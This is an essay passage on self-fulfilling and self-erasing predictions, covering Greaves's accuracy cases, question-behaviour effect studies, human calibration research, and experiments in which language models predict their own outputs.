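Boeken and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts. In their simplified Covid example, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast is many cases, so few people fall ill, and does nothing if the forecast is few cases, so many people fall ill. Either forecast turns out wrong, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

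Suppose Maya's confidence affects whether she runs only by affecting whether she sets a second alarm. She can put her chance of running at 0.9 with the second alarm and 0.3 without it, and both figures hold whatever she believes. Ordinary scoring can still give her a reason to misreport, because the score uses only the figure for the choice she makes, and a run with probability 0.9 has a better expected score (0.09, where lower is better) than one with probability 0.3 (0.21). Her sister also needs to know whether Maya will set the second alarm, which a conditional forecast leaves out.

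### Choosing a belief for its accuracy

Should Maya then believe that she has no chance of running, since that belief would score better on average than 0.4? In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined whether people should choose beliefs for the accuracy they produce. In one of her cases, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her the less she expects it, so if her credence is p, her chance of promotion is 1 − p. Choosing for accuracy gives a sensible answer here, because the only fixed point, 1/2, also has the best expected Brier score, 0.25. In another case, Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will make it. Every credence is a fixed point for him, but the expected score is best at 0 and 1, where the outcome is certain.

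In Greaves's hardest case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out if Emily is certain that the first child is there, and will definitely come out if she is certain that the first child isn't. If she is certain that the first child is there, her best credence for each of the ten is 1/2, which gives her a total expected penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for inaccuracy. If she convinces herself that the first child isn't there and that the other ten will come out, her penalty is 1 for the first child and 0 for the rest. She would therefore be more accurate overall if she denied that the child in front of her was there.

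Emily gives up accuracy about one thing to gain it about others. Most people think this would be irrational. Greaves found no decision theory for beliefs that agreed with them in every such case. She took this as support for the view that rational belief is not a matter of pursuing accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster can face the same temptation with a single yes-or-no question, as Maya does.

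Maya should not adopt a credence of 0 in running just because it would score well. If she knows her response function, she knows that she would still run on one morning in five after adopting it, so she would be certain of staying in bed while knowing that she might well get up. Anscombe's detective is supposed to record what the shopper buys, and he would do his job badly if he talked the shopper into buying fewer things to make the record easier to keep. Maya's credence of 0 scores well in much the same way, by making her behavior easier to predict.

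### Does asking people change what they do?

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman tested whether people's predictions affect their conduct. He asked one group to predict whether they would agree to a request, which someone else made later. A second group received the request without having predicted anything. Comparing the two groups' behavior tests whether predicting changed it, while comparing the first group's predictions with the second group's behavior tests how accurate the predictions were when they couldn't influence the outcome. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviews Sherman's three experiments, the first three below, and later studies with the same design.

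| Action | People | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting | Did it without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own views | 36 | 29% | 33% | 67% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the phone | 52 | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Collect for a cancer charity for three hours | 91 | 48% | 31% | 4% |
| Vote for president, 1984 | 56 | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| Vote in a close Senate race, 1986 | 1,139 | 100% | 86% | 87% |
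| Vote in a minor primary, 1987 | 346 | 83% | 44% | 35% |
| Pledge money to their old college | 390 | 53% | 46% | 46% |

In Sherman's experiments, people predicted better behavior from themselves than he observed in a second group that had not been asked to predict. The people who made predictions then behaved almost as well as they had predicted. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing".

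Comparing each person's behavior with their own prediction would hide this. In the charity experiment, 13 of the 22 people who had said yes agreed to help, and 22 of the 23 who had said no refused, so 35 of the 45 predictions (78%) came true. Yamaguchi (2007) calculates in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (roughly, "Reactivity and self-generated predictive validity") how many predictions could have come true if making them had not influenced behavior. If 48% of people say yes and only 4% would have agreed anyway, at most 56% of the predictions can come true. For the essay, the limit is 63%, but 14 of 15 predictions came true. So part of what looks like self-knowledge was an effect of making the prediction.

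The larger studies had much less striking results. Spangenberg and Greenwald attribute the Senate result to high turnout, which left little room for improvement, and the college result to alumni resenting a question they saw as manipulative. When they omit these two studies, the average correlation between predicting and acting rises from 0.130 to 0.205. Their explanations may be right, but the two studies include more than half of the people in the review, and it is risky to drop the biggest failures after seeing the results. In 2010 David Nickerson and Todd Rogers reported a far larger experiment, with 287,228 people, from the 2008 US election campaign. Asking people to predict whether they would vote had no significant effect on turnout.

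Psychologists now call the phenomenon the question-behaviour effect, and several teams have combined studies to estimate its size. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations across 116 published tests. If half of a group would act anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to about 59%. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, got a slightly higher estimate of 0.28. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, combined 94 tests and got 0.14, which would raise the share from 50% to about 56%. They found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies and cite a review of health behaviour that put the effect at only 0.09.

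If null results tend to go unpublished, an average of published tests will be too high, so the lower estimates deserve more trust. Asking people about their future behavior probably does change it a little, but Sherman's jump from 4% to 31% does not show the usual size of the effect. The kind of question may matter too. In the data Wood and colleagues collected, the effect was 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict what they would do and 0.12 when they asked only about intentions. It was also larger for easy and socially desirable acts. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations, such as the idea that people act on a prediction to avoid the discomfort of being inconsistent.

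These experiments compare people who answered a question with people who didn't, so none of them measures a response function f, which describes how the same person would act at different credences, such as 0.3 and 0.7. To estimate f, an experimenter would have to raise or lower people's credences at random, check that the credences had changed, and then see what people did.

### How accurate are people?

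In 1990, Robert Vallone and colleagues asked students to predict things about themselves, such as whether they would drop a course or move off campus, and to say how sure they were of each prediction. The students were 84% sure on average, which implies being wrong 16% of the time, but they were wrong nearly twice that often. Even when they said they were completely sure, they were wrong about 15% of the time. Because the students gave probabilities, the study tests calibration directly, and it found them overconfident. It doesn't measure whether predicting changed what they did, because it had no comparison group that made no predictions. If predicting made the students more likely to act as they had predicted, as Sherman found, they may have been even worse at predicting than these results suggest.

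In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked said they would buy a daffodil, but on average they expected only 56% of their fellow students to buy one. In the end, 43% did. The students overestimated how likely everyone was to buy a flower, but they overestimated themselves much more. This study, too, tests whether predictions are accurate, not whether making them changes what people do.

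The daffodil figures don't prove overconfidence, because they don't show any student's credence. A student who is 51% confident of buying a flower will say yes if she has to choose. Suppose the 83% who said yes had a credence of 0.51 and the rest had a credence of 0.04. The average credence would then be 0.43, which matches the share of students who bought one. Probably few students were so close to undecided, but yes-or-no answers can't rule it out, so Vallone's probabilities are better evidence.

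Rogers and Masa Aida compared what 29,403 Americans said in pre-election surveys with official records of who voted. Many people who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't did. Such errors can cancel out in the turnout total. If 15 people in a hundred wrongly say they will vote and another 15 wrongly say they won't, the survey predicts total turnout correctly but is wrong about 30 individuals. Past voting predicted who would vote better than people's own predictions did. This study also tests the accuracy of predictions, not whether asking for them changes behavior, because it had no unsurveyed comparison group.

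So most people would predict their own behaviour better if they checked their diaries to see what they had done before. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies of what people consider when they predict their own behaviour. People's predictions became more accurate when they considered how often they had done the thing before, and also when they considered their own dispositions.

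If Maya feels completely sure that she will run and knows only that students who felt that way were wrong 15% of the time, 0.85 is a reasonable credence. But she also has her own record, so she shouldn't rely on the students' results alone. If she has run on 59 of the 60 mornings when she felt this sure, the students' error rate should hardly lower her credence. If she has run on only 30 of them, even 0.85 is much too high.

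### Language models predicting their own outputs

Researchers have put similar questions to language models. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. In one task, a model had to name a specific word, such as the second, of the answer it would give to a question, without first writing the answer. The best model was right 60% of the time and the worst 38%.

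A high score alone wouldn't show that a model knows anything special about itself, since any good model might guess how such answers usually begin. Naphade and colleagues therefore had other models make the same predictions. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But that comparison combines four tasks, and two of them aren't forecasts. In one, a model identifies the question that led to a given answer, and in the other it guesses a secret word from its own clues.

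The rival models also had no record of how the model they were predicting had behaved. Maya's prediction of whether she will run is more impressive if it beats that of a neighbour who has read her diary than if it beats a stranger's. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues gave the rival such a record by training a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model, which had been through similar training, still predicted itself better, but only on fairly simple tasks.

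Another of Naphade and colleagues' tasks used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. They had a model reason through each dilemma step by step ten times, each time then giving a probability for each option, and averaged the ten answers. In separate runs, they asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude. They also asked for its immediate "gut" answer as a baseline, because a model whose reasoning never changed its answers could predict its conclusions just by giving its first answer. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the predictions were closer to the reasoned answers than the gut answers were, so they apparently accounted for some of the effect of reasoning.

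These tests measure whether a model's self-predictions are accurate, not whether they influence its conclusions. The model makes its prediction in one run and reaches its conclusion in another, so the conclusion can't depend on the prediction. The dilemma task also compares the prediction with an average of stated probabilities, not a count of choices. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first option after every round of reasoning might choose that option every time if it had to act.

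An experimenter could, however, count a model's choices by restarting it from the same state, with the same prompt, a thousand times. If it chooses the first option 700 times, 0.7 is a relative frequency in a class whose members differ only in the random numbers the computer used to pick each word. Such a series comes much closer to what von Mises wanted than any diary. Nobody can do the same for Maya, because she gets one attempt at this Tuesday and will remember it on Wednesday.

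The frequency still depends on choices the experimenter makes. If the program always picks the most likely next word, the frequency will normally be 0 or 1, and a slight change in the wording of the dilemma can change it. But if the settings and the rest of the prompt stay fixed, the experimenter can estimate something like a response function by adding a prediction of 0.3 to the prompt in some runs and 0.7 in others, then counting the choices that follow. This may not measure the effect of a credence, because the number in the prompt need not be what the model would otherwise have predicted. The frequency also doesn't measure the model's prediction of its own choice. A model that chooses the first option in 700 of 1,000 runs may give a probability of 0.9 when asked, and the experimenter can then say that it is overconfident about this dilemma without pooling it with any others.
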